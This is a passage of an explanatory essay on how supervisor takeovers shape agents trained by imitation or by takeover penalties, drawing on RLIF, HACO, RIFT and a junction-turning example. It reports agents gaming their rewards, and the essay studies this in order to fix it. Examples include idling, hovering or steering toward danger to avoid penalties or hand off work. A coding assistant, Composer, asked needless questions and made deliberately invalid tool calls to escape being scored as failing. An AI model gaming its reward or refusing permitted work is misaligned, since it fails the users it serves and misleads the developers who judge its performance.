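The same paper shows why developers can't simply tell supervisors to hold back. On a simulated humanoid, the researchers used HG-DAgger to train policies on equal amounts of data from either prompt or late takeovers. The policies earned 4,165 points with prompt takeovers and 3,343 with late ones, since a late correction shows how to escape a bad situation but not how to avoid it. The supervisor was a trained program that reacted to real errors. A nervous person's early takeovers would mix useful lessons about avoiding bad situations with needless ones.

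### A teacher that objects to any difference

Xue and colleagues analysed the second route in 2023, with their software teacher and student. Under their cruder rule, the action rule, the teacher takes over when the student is too unlikely to do what the teacher would do:

takeover if E[log π_s(a | s)] < ε, with a drawn from the teacher's policy π_t

Here π_s is the student's policy and ε is the threshold. Xue and colleagues prove that the total reward earned under shared control can't exceed the teacher's own by more than a slack term, or fall below it by more than the same amount:

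J(π_t) − slack ≤ J(π_b) ≤ J(π_t) + slack

slack = √2 × (1 − β) × R_max × √(H − ε) / (1 − γ)²

J is the average total reward, π_b is the combined behaviour of teacher and student, and R_max is the largest reward for one step. β is the takeover rate, weighted by how much the two policies differ, and H measures how varied the teacher's choices are.

The bound holds because the teacher drives wherever the two policies differ a lot, so the student drives only where it does nearly what the teacher would have done. The car therefore always behaves much like the teacher and earns about as much reward, however good the student's policy is.

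In their example of the car stuck behind a slow vehicle, the conservative teacher takes the wheel as soon as the student starts to pull out, and steers back into the lane. After a hundred attempts, the log contains only the start of each manoeuvre and no completed pass. At the junction, a supervisor who always prefers to wait, and who stops every turn, likewise holds the car to 5 points per gap, although turning would earn 7.9.

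However, the bound is so loose that its numerical value is nearly useless. With γ = 0.99, the value that Xue and colleagues used in their experiments, no policy can earn more than 100 × R_max in total. Yet if β is 0.5 and √(H − ε) is 0.1, the slack is about 707 × R_max. The theorem shows that a less tolerant teacher leaves the student less room, but the evidence that this limit matters in practice has to come from the example and the experiments. The theorem also concerns what the teacher and student earn together during training. A student that learns from rewards might still do better on its own, but one that only copies the teacher has no better driving to learn from.

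Researchers still model supervisors this way. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a network to predict when a person would step in, on the assumption that a takeover is unlikely if the agent does exactly what the person would do.

### Taking over only when value drops

Xue and colleagues' remedy is the value rule:

takeover if V(s) − E[Q(s, a)] > δ, with a drawn from the student's policy

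V and Q are the teacher's values, and δ is the loss that it tolerates. The guarantee now has a floor and no ceiling:

J(π_b) ≥ J(π_t) − (1 − β) × δ / (1 − γ)

Each step the student takes can lose at most δ, and summing those losses with the discount γ gives at most δ / (1 − γ). With the paper's settings of δ = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, the pair might earn up to 120 points less than the teacher alone, which is six times the bonus for reaching the destination. This guarantee is also loose, though far tighter than the one for the action rule.

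The teacher's Q-value for an action is the expected return if the student takes that action and the teacher drives from then on, so the rule doesn't quite measure whether overtaking is worthwhile. If the teacher would steer straight back into the lane, pulling out amounts to a brief swerve, with a value slightly below that of staying in the lane. The student can overtake because each such swerve lowers the value by less than δ. If δ were zero, a conservative teacher could still block the manoeuvre at its first step.

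The experiments clearly favour the value rule. Xue and colleagues used teachers of high, medium and low skill to train students on 100 scenes in a driving simulator, then tested the students on 50 other scenes. Their method reached good performance within 200,000 steps with every teacher, and its students ended up better than the weaker teachers. EGPO, an earlier method that uses a version of the action rule, was held back by the medium- and low-skill teachers and had more crashes and lane departures during training. Xue and colleagues' own method also performed poorly when they put the action rule into it, which is good evidence that the rule itself makes the difference. EGPO did best on one task, balancing a pendulum, where the student controls only one number and the teacher's action is never far from the right one.

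None of this tests imitation with a human supervisor. The students learned from the task's reward, with a penalty for takeovers, rather than only copying the teacher. Xue and colleagues list the need for a reward as a limitation. They also trained ten networks to estimate the teacher's values, using 50,000 steps of the teacher's driving with random noise added so that the data included actions the teacher wouldn't normally take. Researchers couldn't safely add such noise to a person's steering in real traffic, and a person who never overtakes provides no data about overtaking. The teacher is also designed to take over as a precaution when the ten networks' estimates for the student's action differ too much.

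Developers could ask supervisors to follow the value rule and take over only when they expect a clearly worse result. That might reduce takeovers caused by habit or a different driving style. It wouldn't help with a supervisor who judges each turn by its worst 4% of cases, because that supervisor would sincerely report a large drop in value.

### How slow corrections are

Corrections can also be slow. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured this in a study of eight people supervising a simulated arm. For each action, they estimated how many steps the arm would still need to reach its goal, then divided that number by the steps it would need after the best action. This ratio averaged 1.91 for demonstrations of the whole task and 3.16 for corrections.

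A single small movement can hardly triple the remaining time unless the arm is almost at its goal or has just dropped something. The average of 3.16 may therefore come mostly from a few such moments, or from errors in the learned values, and it doesn't mean that a correction took three times as long as it should have. A second measure covers whole corrections and is easier to interpret. In 83% of them, the arm approached its goal more slowly than the trained reference policy would have moved it.

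Slow corrections needn't come from fear, since nothing in the simulation could get hurt. *DemoSpeedup* (2025), a method for speeding up cloned policies, attributes slow data collection partly to equipment delays and to the differences between human and robot bodies. An agent that copies a correction learns its pauses whether they come from caution or clumsiness.

Agents that imitate a supervisor also tend to work at the supervisor's pace. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared imitation with learning from a reward for success, using the same amount of human help for each, on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard. The imitating policies, most of them trained with HG-DAgger, took 9.6 seconds per task on average, against 5.4 seconds for the reward-trained policies. The HG-DAgger policies also didn't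 get faster as training went on. The paper's explanation is that imitation has no mechanism for improving on the data.

Training only on fast examples is a poor fix. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the fastest 16,609 of 74,546 robot demonstrations. These were 1.5 times as fast as the full set, but the resulting policy moved only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on everything. On a real robot that stacked cups, a policy trained on the shortest quarter of the episodes succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 for the policy trained on all of them. Its successful trials also took longer, at 7.1 seconds compared with 6.0.

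Moon and colleagues got better results by keeping every demonstration and changing its timing. They trained a model to predict how fast the quicker demonstrators would move along a given path, then used it to retime all the demonstrations. The retrained robot stacked the cups in 3.5 seconds and again succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. Much of the gain came around grasps and releases, where people operating a robot remotely tend to hesitate. The method can't produce a faster pace than someone has demonstrated, and it has been shown to work only on whole demonstrations, not on corrections.

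Retiming would be dangerous at the junction because oncoming cars keep moving, whereas cups stay where they are however fast the robot moves. The method removes pauses, so it would delete the wait for a gap along with the needless hesitation. The car has to learn when to go, so a developer can't speed up the example without changing what the car learns from it.

### What reweighting and filtering can repair

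HG-DAgger's successors mostly change how much each part of the log counts in training. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) describes two of them, IWR and Sirius. IWR also trains on the robot's own actions, at a lower weight than the corrections, which makes learning more stable. Sirius removes a short stretch of the log before each takeover, because people need time to react and the robot was probably already going wrong.

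The junction shows how far such changes can go. The table covers the first round of training, with the supervisor's original ten turns and ten waits included in every row and every example given equal weight:

| What the developer adds to the original data | Turns | Waits | How often the new policy turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrections only | 10 | 25 | 29% |
| corrections and the agent's own driving | 45 | 75 | 38% |
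| the agent's own driving, without the corrections | 45 | 60 | 43% |
| the agent's own driving, with the 15 interrupted turns completed | 60 | 60 | 50% |

Including the agent's own driving in the training data helps, because the data then contains the 35 turns that the supervisor allowed. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) tested this approach on two real tasks, folding a box and hanging a jacket. After two rounds, robots trained on full runs got 79.8% of the way through the tasks on average, compared with 69.8% for robots trained only on the corrections. The comparison measured progress, not speed or boldness, so it supports using full runs but doesn't show that they reduce caution.

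The third row shows the result when a developer identifies all 15 precautionary takeovers and deletes the corrections. The agent still becomes more timid than it was, because the data includes its own waits but lacks the interrupted turns. No weighting scheme can restore an example that the supervisor prevented. The agent gets back to 50% only in the last row, which requires a replay that shows how the turns would have ended. Even then, the policy only returns to its original mixture, because copying cannot reveal that turning is the better choice every time.

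Some current weighting schemes make the problem worse. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest for robots, gives corrections the highest weight and reduces the weight of the robot's own actions to zero over the five seconds before each takeover. It assumes that a person's correction is necessarily better than the robot's action. This makes sense if the supervisor steps in only when a fold is failing, as they were meant to here. But when a takeover is precautionary, the same weights erase the start of a good action and emphasise a needless correction. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections don't reliably improve on the robot's action, and *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, treats them as mixed in quality.

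Filtering is more useful for corrections that go on too long. A supervisor who has rescued the robot may keep controlling it in situations it could already handle, and each extra second adds more data recorded at the supervisor's pace. *AutoIntervene* (2026) hands control back automatically once the robot's situation and its intended action both resemble the demonstrations again. Across seven tasks, this gave a higher average success rate than letting operators decide when to hand it back.

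A developer can also stop relying on corrections after the early stages. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robots first learned from demonstrations and HG-DAgger, then copied only successful runs from across the fleet, with extra weight on moments that resembled recent failures. On a phone-packing task with 96 robots, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% without new corrections. Supervisors did not cut off bold attempts during this stage, so those that succeeded stayed in the data. But operators labelled each run only as a success or a failure, so a slow success counted as much as a quick one. The approach depends on letting failed attempts happen, which is acceptable when packing phones but not when turning across traffic.

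## Penalising the agent for each takeover

An agent that copies corrections learns only what the supervisor shows it. A takeover penalty avoids this limit because it depends on when the supervisor steps in, not on how well they act afterwards. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while one penalised for the takeover can learn to avoid such situations.

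An agent that learns only to avoid takeovers has no reason to do its task. If the supervisor never takes over from an idle agent, the agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing.

### How RLIF scores an agent

Luo and colleagues call their method RLIF, for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback. It works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of demonstrations, with a reward of 0 for every step.
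2. Let the agent act while the supervisor watches.
3. When the supervisor takes over, give −1 to the agent's last action before the takeover. Give every other action 0.
4. Add everything to the data, including the correction, retrain the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and go back to step 2.

The value of a situation is then minus the expected number of takeovers to come, with later ones counting for less:

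V(s) = −E[sum of γᵗ over every future step t at which a takeover happens]

The agent's return can't rise above 0, and every policy that never triggers a takeover reaches 0, whether it does the task well or not at all. Discounting also means that an agent gains by delaying a takeover it can't avoid. With γ = 0.99, the value Luo and colleagues used, a takeover 100 steps away lowers the return by 0.37, compared with 1 for an immediate takeover.

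RLIF still works well when takeovers follow the value rule, as the pen-rotating task showed. The gap was even wider on a simulated two-legged walker, where the supervisor scored about 20 on the same scale. RLIF agents scored 103 when takeovers followed the value rule and 19 when takeovers were random, while HG-DAgger agents scored 12. With a much less accurate estimate of value, the score under the value rule fell from 103 to 34.

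Penalising takeovers also worked when a person was supervising. A real robot arm learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate after seven rounds of training. The operator stepped in when the arm seemed to be performing badly, which presumably included hanging motionless above the cloth. If so, idling would have reduced the arm's reward, just as a failed attempt did. Stepping in when the arm idled would fit Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people supervising a simulated arm mostly intervened when progress stalled.

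Luo and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the trained policy:

V* − V(trained) ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here V* is the best possible value, V_exp is the value of the supervisor's own policy, and V_ref is the value of the policy by which the supervisor judges the agent. As before, δ is the supervisor's tolerance, and ε measures how often the trained policy departs from those two policies. The proof assumes that the supervisor compares actions by their average value for the task, so the guarantee doesn't cover a supervisor who stops a turn because of its worst 4% of outcomes. Even if it did, it would be weak at the junction. If the supervisor prefers waiting and would also wait when driving, V_ref and V_exp are both 5, and the guarantee allows a loss of at least 2.9, which is as much as the agent would lose by never turning.

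### The penalty at the junction

Suppose an uneasy supervisor stops half of the car's turns, with no pattern that the car could learn, and waits for a bigger gap instead. The turns that go ahead are worth 7.9 on average. The others end in a wait worth 5, minus a takeover penalty λ:

- Turn: 0.5 × 7.9 + 0.5 × (5 − λ) = 6.45 − 0.5λ
- Wait: 5

Turning is better as long as the penalty λ is below 2.9. Above that, the car does best by never turning, even though half of its turns would have gone ahead and nearly all of those would have succeeded.

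The break-even penalty depends heavily on how nervous the supervisor is. If the supervisor stops a share q of the turns, it is 2.9 × (1 − q) / q:

| Share of turns that the supervisor stops | Penalty above which the car never turns |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26.1 |
| 30% | 6.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.3 |

A penalty of 5 would therefore be harmless with a supervisor who stops three turns in ten, but with one who stops half of them, the agent would never turn.

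These figures assume that the car also receives the task reward. RLIF leaves it out, so turning is worth −0.5λ and waiting is worth 0. Waiting scores higher however small the penalty is, and it would still do so if the supervisor stopped only one turn in a hundred, because turning earns no reward to offset the penalty.

Only takeovers that make a waiting car go can change this. If the supervisor also interrupts a share w of the waits, waiting is worth −wλ, and the car chooses whichever action the supervisor interrupts less often. A simulated supervisor that follows the value rule with β = 0.95 and a threshold of 1 interrupts 95% of waits and 5% of turns, so the car learns to turn. A person who stops half the turns and hurries a third of the waits teaches the car to wait. If the log leaves out taps on the accelerator, w will be zero no matter how impatient the driver was.

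Training on the task reward without a penalty can fail, as the motorcycle behind the van shows. Turning into that gap is worth −11, but if the supervisor stops every attempt, the car always ends up waiting and collects 5. Starting the turn then earns the same in training as waiting, so the car has no reason to refuse the gap and may crash once nobody is watching. Any penalty above zero makes waiting the better choice, so with a supervisor who stops half of the ordinary turns, the developer needs a penalty between 0 and 2.9.

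### Too much penalty, and none

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) reports both failures in a driving simulator. In its method, HACO, a person sits at a steering wheel and takes over when the simulated car gets into danger. The car receives no task reward. It learns two value estimates, one that rates the person's actions above its own and one that predicts the penalty for future takeovers, and it looks for actions that do well on both.

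HACO grades the cost of a takeover by how far the car's action was from the person's:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the car's action and the person's action)

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking. The cost is 0 if the two actions point the same way and 2 if they are opposite, and HACO charges it only at the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues then tried a constant cost of 1, and no cost at all. They tested the trained cars on new roads without a supervisor:

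| Cost of a takeover | Return | Collisions per drive | Drives that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| graded | 349 | 0.79 | 83% |
| constant | 23 | 0.42 | 0% |
| none | 85 | 1.07 | 0% |

The car with the constant cost had the fewest collisions, but Li and colleagues report that it never moved from its starting point. A car that never moved should have scored almost nothing, and this one scored 23 points, so it probably crept forward in some drives. The car with no takeover cost drove straight towards the edge of the road, because in training this had made the person take over and drive for it.

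Li and colleagues suggest that mistimed takeovers, rather than nervous supervision, left the car motionless. People react late, so a constant penalty can fall on an action that was already getting the car out of trouble. The graded cost is small in that case, because the car and the person are doing much the same thing. Each of the two variants was run only once, with one person supervising, so the exact figures may not replicate. The motionless car still illustrates what a takeover penalty can do when there is no task reward to oppose it.

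The graded cost is low for small disagreements, but a precautionary takeover that stops a turn is a large one. At the junction, the car accelerates and the supervisor brakes, so their actions are nearly opposite and the cost is close to 2, about twice the constant penalty.

The full version of HACO is also cautious. Li and colleagues concede that their cars drive slowly and often yield at intersections, which they attribute to the corrections, because the person usually slowed the car down to rescue it. Their results are consistent with slow driving. The return includes a reward for speed, and a car trained by ordinary reinforcement learning earned 387 against HACO's 349, though it reached its destination about as often, in 82% of drives.

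### Larger penalties, safer and less productive agents

HACO penalised its agent without giving it a task reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) gave their agents both a task reward and a penalty, and varied the penalty. Their supervisor was an automatic safety system that stepped in when an action looked riskier than what a backup policy would do. One agent, a simulated two-legged runner called a half-cheetah, earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights.

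Wagener and colleagues tested the trained runner with its safety system switched off. As the penalty grew, the runner became safer and received less reward, whichever of the two kinds of safety system it had trained with. Agents with larger penalties also learned to be safe sooner.

Their theory predicts the same trade-off. It limits how much value the trained policy can lose compared with the best policy, and how much riskier the policy can become once nobody is supervising it:

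loss of value ≤ (λ + 1/(1 − γ)) × P + ε

added risk ≤ ε / λ

Here ε is how far training falls short of the best score in the penalised task, which is different from the ε of Luo and colleagues. P is the chance that the best policy would trigger a takeover, with early takeovers counting for more. A larger λ tightens the limit on risk and loosens the limit on lost value. If the best policy never triggers a takeover, P is zero and a penalty of any size does no harm. Every supervisor who stops good actions raises P, so P directly measures how exposed the best policy is to precautionary takeovers.

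Rewards in this theory lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 no policy can earn more than 100 in total. With a penalty of 1, the trained policy may lose up to 101 × P, where P is the chance that the best policy would trigger a takeover. If P is 10%, this limit is about a tenth of the highest possible total, but the real loss could be much smaller.

Of that 101, the term 1/(1 − γ) contributes 100 and the explicit penalty contributes 1. The first term is there because Wagener and colleagues treat a takeover as the end of the agent's run, after which it can earn nothing more. A developer can therefore penalise takeovers heavily by ending the run, without writing a penalty into the reward.

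Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the Moon. They set the takeover penalty to zero and trained the agent only to stay close to a policy it already had, so it should have kept landing as before. But each takeover ended the run and cut off all later reward, so the agent learned to avoid takeovers anyway, and its success rate collapsed.

The same thing can happen at the junction. If training gives the car nothing after a takeover, instead of the 5 points for the wait that follows, turning is worth 0.5 × 7.9 = 3.95. The car then prefers to wait, even though the developer set λ to zero. Ending the run acts as a penalty of 5. Pronovost and colleagues avoid this by stopping the run but still crediting the agent with the estimated value of the next situation. The agent's last action before a takeover then has a target value of −1 + γV(next situation)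 instead of −1.

In Wagener and colleagues' experiments, any explicit penalty above zero was enough for the runner to learn to be safe when the safety system planned several steps ahead. A system that looked only one step ahead needed a fairly large penalty. Wagener and colleagues think this is because that system sometimes stepped in when the agent had no acceptable action left. A car at a junction can nearly always wait, so a small penalty should be enough to teach it to refuse the gap with the motorcycle.

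### Why avoiding takeovers doesn't define a task

Pronovost and colleagues' 2026 analysis explains in general terms what an agent can and can't learn from avoiding takeovers. They describe the supervisor by a function φ(s, a), the probability of an emergency stop when the agent takes action a in situation s. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t)

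The policy's takeover rate is then a weighted sum:

takeover rate = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

The possible tables of frequencies d form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in a space of many dimensions. Because the takeover rate is a weighted sum of these frequencies, the tables with the lowest rate form a face of that solid, which may be as small as a single corner or as large as the whole solid. Every policy on this face is equally good at avoiding takeovers, so a takeover penalty doesn't favour any of them over the others.

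The size of the face depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, only the best policy is left, but if the supervisor forbids just one action in one situation, nearly every policy is left, including many that never do the task. Pronovost and colleagues call takeovers informative if the policies on the face differ little in task reward, measured by the largest gap between any two of them.

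This measure compares only the policies that remain after the takeovers, so it can't detect when a nervous supervisor has ruled out the best one. At the junction, a supervisor who sometimes stops a turn and never interrupts a wait leaves only the policy of always waiting. The gap between the remaining policies is then zero, so these takeovers count as perfectly informative, even though they ruled out the best policy and left one worth 2.9 points less.

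Takeovers can also rule out actions that the supervisor never objected to. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an allowed action can still lead to a situation where a takeover is unavoidable. Suppose the supervisor stops every left turn, and also takes over from any car that has blocked the turning lane for a minute. A car in that lane will lose reward whatever it does, so it learns not to enter the lane, and its caution about the turn now affects its choice of route.

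An agent can learn to avoid takeovers without learning to do its task. In one Moon-landing experiment, a simulated supervisor stopped the spacecraft whenever it came down too fast near the ground. The craft could avoid this by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues trained agents with RLIF, and these learned to stay away from the ground, so they avoided takeovers very well but did not land.

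They attribute the result to RLIF's learning algorithm, which adds a small bonus for varied behaviour. Once an agent has learned to avoid takeovers, that bonus is the only thing left for it to increase, as if the task had no reward. Its behaviour then depends partly on chance, and RLIF agents behaved quite differently from one run to the next. On the half-cheetah, one RLIF agent bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

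### Staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It starts from an earlier policy π₀, which a developer might get by copying demonstrations, and trains the agent to maximise the discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the old one's, and ω sets how heavily RIFT penalises that departure. Among the policies that avoid takeovers, RIFT favours the one most like the old policy. The agent can then learn from the takeovers what to stop doing while keeping some information about the task from the old policy.

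In the experiment with fast descents, RIFT agents landed. When takeovers followed the value rule, RIFT succeeded in 99% of Moon landings, compared with 62% for RLIF. When every takeover came 32 steps late, RIFT stayed at 99% and RLIF fell to 1%. RIFT's results remained near-optimal when ω varied by a factor of ten or more.

Pronovost and colleagues also added false alarms, in which the supervisor stopped the craft for no reason. They set the rate by the chance that a typical successful landing would contain at least one:

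| Chance of a false alarm during a landing | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 99% |
| 80% | 47% | 92% |
| 95% | 38% | 85% |
| 99% | 59% | 61% |

This result may not apply to a nervous supervisor, because the false alarms came at random. They occurred during hovering, drifting and landing alike, so they didn't make any one action look worse than another. They did harm mainly by cutting runs short, which left the agent with less data. A nervous person's false alarms cluster on the actions that look risky, so a penalty will teach the agent to avoid those actions.

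In another experiment, closer to that case, Pronovost and colleagues made the supervisor stop descents at speeds that the expert policy itself used. The RIFT agents still learned to land, but they approached the ground more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy. If an attempt failed, they could circle back and try again. Pronovost and colleagues reasonably present this as a sign that RIFT can discover new ways of doing a task. The slower approach is also a mild form of inherited caution, because the agents slowed down to satisfy the supervisor even though the expert had shown that the task didn't require it.

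The spacecraft could satisfy this supervisor and still land. At the junction, the car has to turn or wait, and there RIFT does worse. For a single decision, the policy that maximises RIFT's objective is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(−φ(a) / ω)

Suppose the earlier policy turns at 90% of gaps and doesn't notice motorcycles. The supervisor stops half of the turns into ordinary gaps and every turn into a gap with a motorcycle behind the van. The trained car then behaves as follows:

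| ω | Turns into ordinary gaps | Turns into gaps with a motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.04% |

With a large ω, the car keeps its good habit of turning but also keeps turning in front of motorcycles, while a small ω makes it give up both. No value of ω produces the right behaviour in both situations, because the method treats every takeover as the same kind of evidence, whether it was needed or precautionary. Pronovost and colleagues' main theorem describes the limit as ω approaches zero, where the car never turns, however often the earlier policy did.

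A timid earlier policy is as much of a problem. After three rounds of copying an uneasy supervisor's corrections, the car in this example turned at only 20% of ordinary gaps. If a developer used that car's policy as the starting point for RIFT and the supervisor never stepped in again, the car would keep turning at 20% of gaps, because nothing in the objective rewards turning. If the supervisor still stopped half of its turns, the figure would fall to 13% with ω = 1. It could rise only if the supervisor penalised waiting. Developers who get their earlier policy by copying should check that it isn't too cautious before using it.

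Pronovost and colleagues tested how much RIFT depends on the earlier policy by building a case where it should fail. They trained that policy from scratch on the takeover penalty alone, so it contained no information about the task beyond what the takeovers provided. It landed in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT left that rate almost unchanged, as the theory predicted. The researchers also prove that if more than one policy avoids takeovers, no fixed rule for choosing among them is right for every task, so information about the task has to come from a source other than the takeovers.

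Pronovost and colleagues used only simulated supervisors, which followed a well-trained policy's value estimates or simple physical rules. They explain that they couldn't have controlled people's takeovers so precisely. That was a reasonable choice for testing the theory, but nobody yet knows how well RIFT works when a real person takes over out of unease. Such takeovers would probably resemble the forbidden descents more than the random false alarms.

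### A coding agent that asked questions instead of editing

A similar incentive appeared in a commercial product that wasn't trained on takeovers. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, Composer, that can change a user's code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns real users' responses to Composer's work into rewards for training it. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours.

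Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid being penalised for bad code by not writing any. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a flaw in the reward function, asking never became the worse choice, however often Composer did it. The share of responses containing edits fell, and Jackson and colleagues write that without a fix it drops "precipitously".

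As an invented example, suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 2, and a question earns 0. On a hard request where Composer has a 60% chance of getting the edit right, editing is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average, so a question scores better even if the request was clear. Asking a question, like waiting at the junction, is the one action that can never lose points.

The comparison is imperfect because Cursor's signal was users' response to edits, and Composer was not penalised for being stopped. A user who gets a question also has to answer it before the work can continue, so the delay affects someone who can complain. The case still shows that an agent in a deployed product can become reluctant to act when its reward includes the harm from acting but not the harm from failing to act.

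Jackson and colleagues say that they caught the problem through monitoring and stabilised the behaviour by changing the reward function. They don't describe the new reward, but they do describe how a related fault was fixed. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

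## Deciding whose attitude to risk the agent should have

Cursor could treat Composer's reluctance to edit as a fault because the company knew what it wanted Composer to do. It is harder to say whether a car has a fault if it learned to wait at junctions from an uneasy supervisor. Inherited caution is defined as caution that the task objective doesn't call for, so calling it an error assumes that the objective contains the right attitude to risk.

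Developers often choose an agent's attitude to risk without meaning to. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that the standard method makes agents risk-neutral, because developers write the agents' goals as a score and train them to maximise its average. Many language models now behave this way too. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which the researchers count as fully risk-neutral. Across their wider set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk, and Opus 5.5 very often refused. The bets all had even odds, so they don't show how these models would treat a 1% chance of disaster.

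### Four views of a cautious takeover

A cautious takeover may rest on a mistake. A supervisor who puts the chance of a collision at 3% when it is 1% would presumably let the car turn after seeing the car's record, and the agent should learn from that corrected judgment. People also misjudge the combined effect of repeated risks. *Investment decisions and time horizon* reports an experiment in which business students made systematic errors when they estimated the outcomes of gambles played 5 or 50 times. But disliking risk is not in itself a mistake. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, cite lottery experiments in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, and many philosophers regard such choices as rational. A developer who calls the dislike a bias because it lowers the average score is assuming that people should maximize the average,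 which is the point in dispute.

The people exposed to the risk may also want caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a financial adviser who secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. A client who cares only about money has lost nothing, but one who minds the risk itself has lost something even though the balance went up. Similarly, a passenger could complain that their car darted through a gap, even if it made the turn safely.

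*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, also by Thoma, sets out three possible rules for someone who chooses for others: use any reasonable attitude to risk, use one required attitude, or defer to the person affected. Often nobody knows that person's attitude. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to have them repaired and arrive late.

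Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but overlooks the harm of denying them gains. Giving losses more weight than gains is already a form of risk aversion, so the principle assumes part of what it is meant to justify. The objection is good when gains and losses are of the same kind, as with savings, but weaker at the junction, where one person may lose a leg and another only half a minute. Buchak (2026) has since argued in a conference talk that taking risks for another person is closely connected to sharing benefits and burdens fairly.

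Even if Buchak is right, the principle protects the people at risk, and the supervisor may not be one of them. A safety driver sits in the car and so has a claim to protection, as a passenger does, but a remote operator's unease matters only as evidence about the danger to others.

Supervisors also have reason to protect themselves from blame. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the test driver being distracted by a phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that an automatic braking system, which Uber had disabled, would probably have prevented the crash. As Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. A test driver who knows this case has good reason to brake early, and an employer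 that leaves drivers to answer for crashes can hardly call that irrational.

Still, it is a reason to change who is held responsible for crashes. If the developer trains the car on these takeovers instead, the car learns to protect its supervisor from prosecution, and the extra caution delays passengers. The Uber case is also a warning to developers who remove caution, because the braking system that Uber used in place of the disabled one delayed hard braking by a second, partly to avoid false alarms.

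Finally, caution is reasonable towards an agent that nobody knows well yet. Suppose that, before the car has made any turns, the supervisor puts the chance of a collision at 5%, and holds this belief about as firmly as if they had watched 20 turns and seen one collision. Turning is then worth 10 − 210 × 0.05 = −0.5, so even a supervisor with no dislike of risk should stop the car. After n turns with k collisions, the estimate becomes

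estimated chance of a collision = (1 + k) / (20 + n)

Turning becomes the better choice when the estimate falls below 2.4%, which takes 23 turns without a collision. After 200 turns with two collisions, the estimate is 1.4% and turning is worth 7.1. Takeovers should therefore become rarer as the record grows.

Two things can prevent this. A supervisor who stops every turn never sees the evidence that would change their mind, so the developer has to supply it from replays or from turns made under another supervisor. An agent trained on the early takeovers also stays cautious after the reason for caution has gone, unless the developer removes those takeovers from the data.

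People may not adjust this way on their own. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) studied how people used a chat assistant to carry out operations in a software system. The researchers expected people to use it less for riskier operations, but deletions averaged 0.386 chat interactions and updates 0.250. They concluded that reliance on the assistant depended more on the person than on the task. This is only indirect evidence, because choosing to use an assistant is different from stopping one. But if supervisors are similar, a nervous one will stay nervous, and the developer will have to decide when the agent has earned more freedom.

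Supervisors can grant that freedom for one kind of situation at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing every decision to an AI system requires its values to match the person's almost perfectly. But people routinely and sensibly delegate particular decisions to agents whose values differ from theirs, because those agents are more competent. A supervisor could trust a car to turn across light traffic long before trusting it to turn across heavy traffic.

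### One turn or a thousand

The supervisor decides about one gap, but the developer's training rule decides about every gap the fleet will meet. Over 1,000 independent turns, turning beats waiting by 2,900 points on average, and the spread of the total is small compared with that lead:

standard deviation of one turn = 210 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 20.9

standard deviation of 1,000 turns = 20.9 × √1,000 ≈ 660

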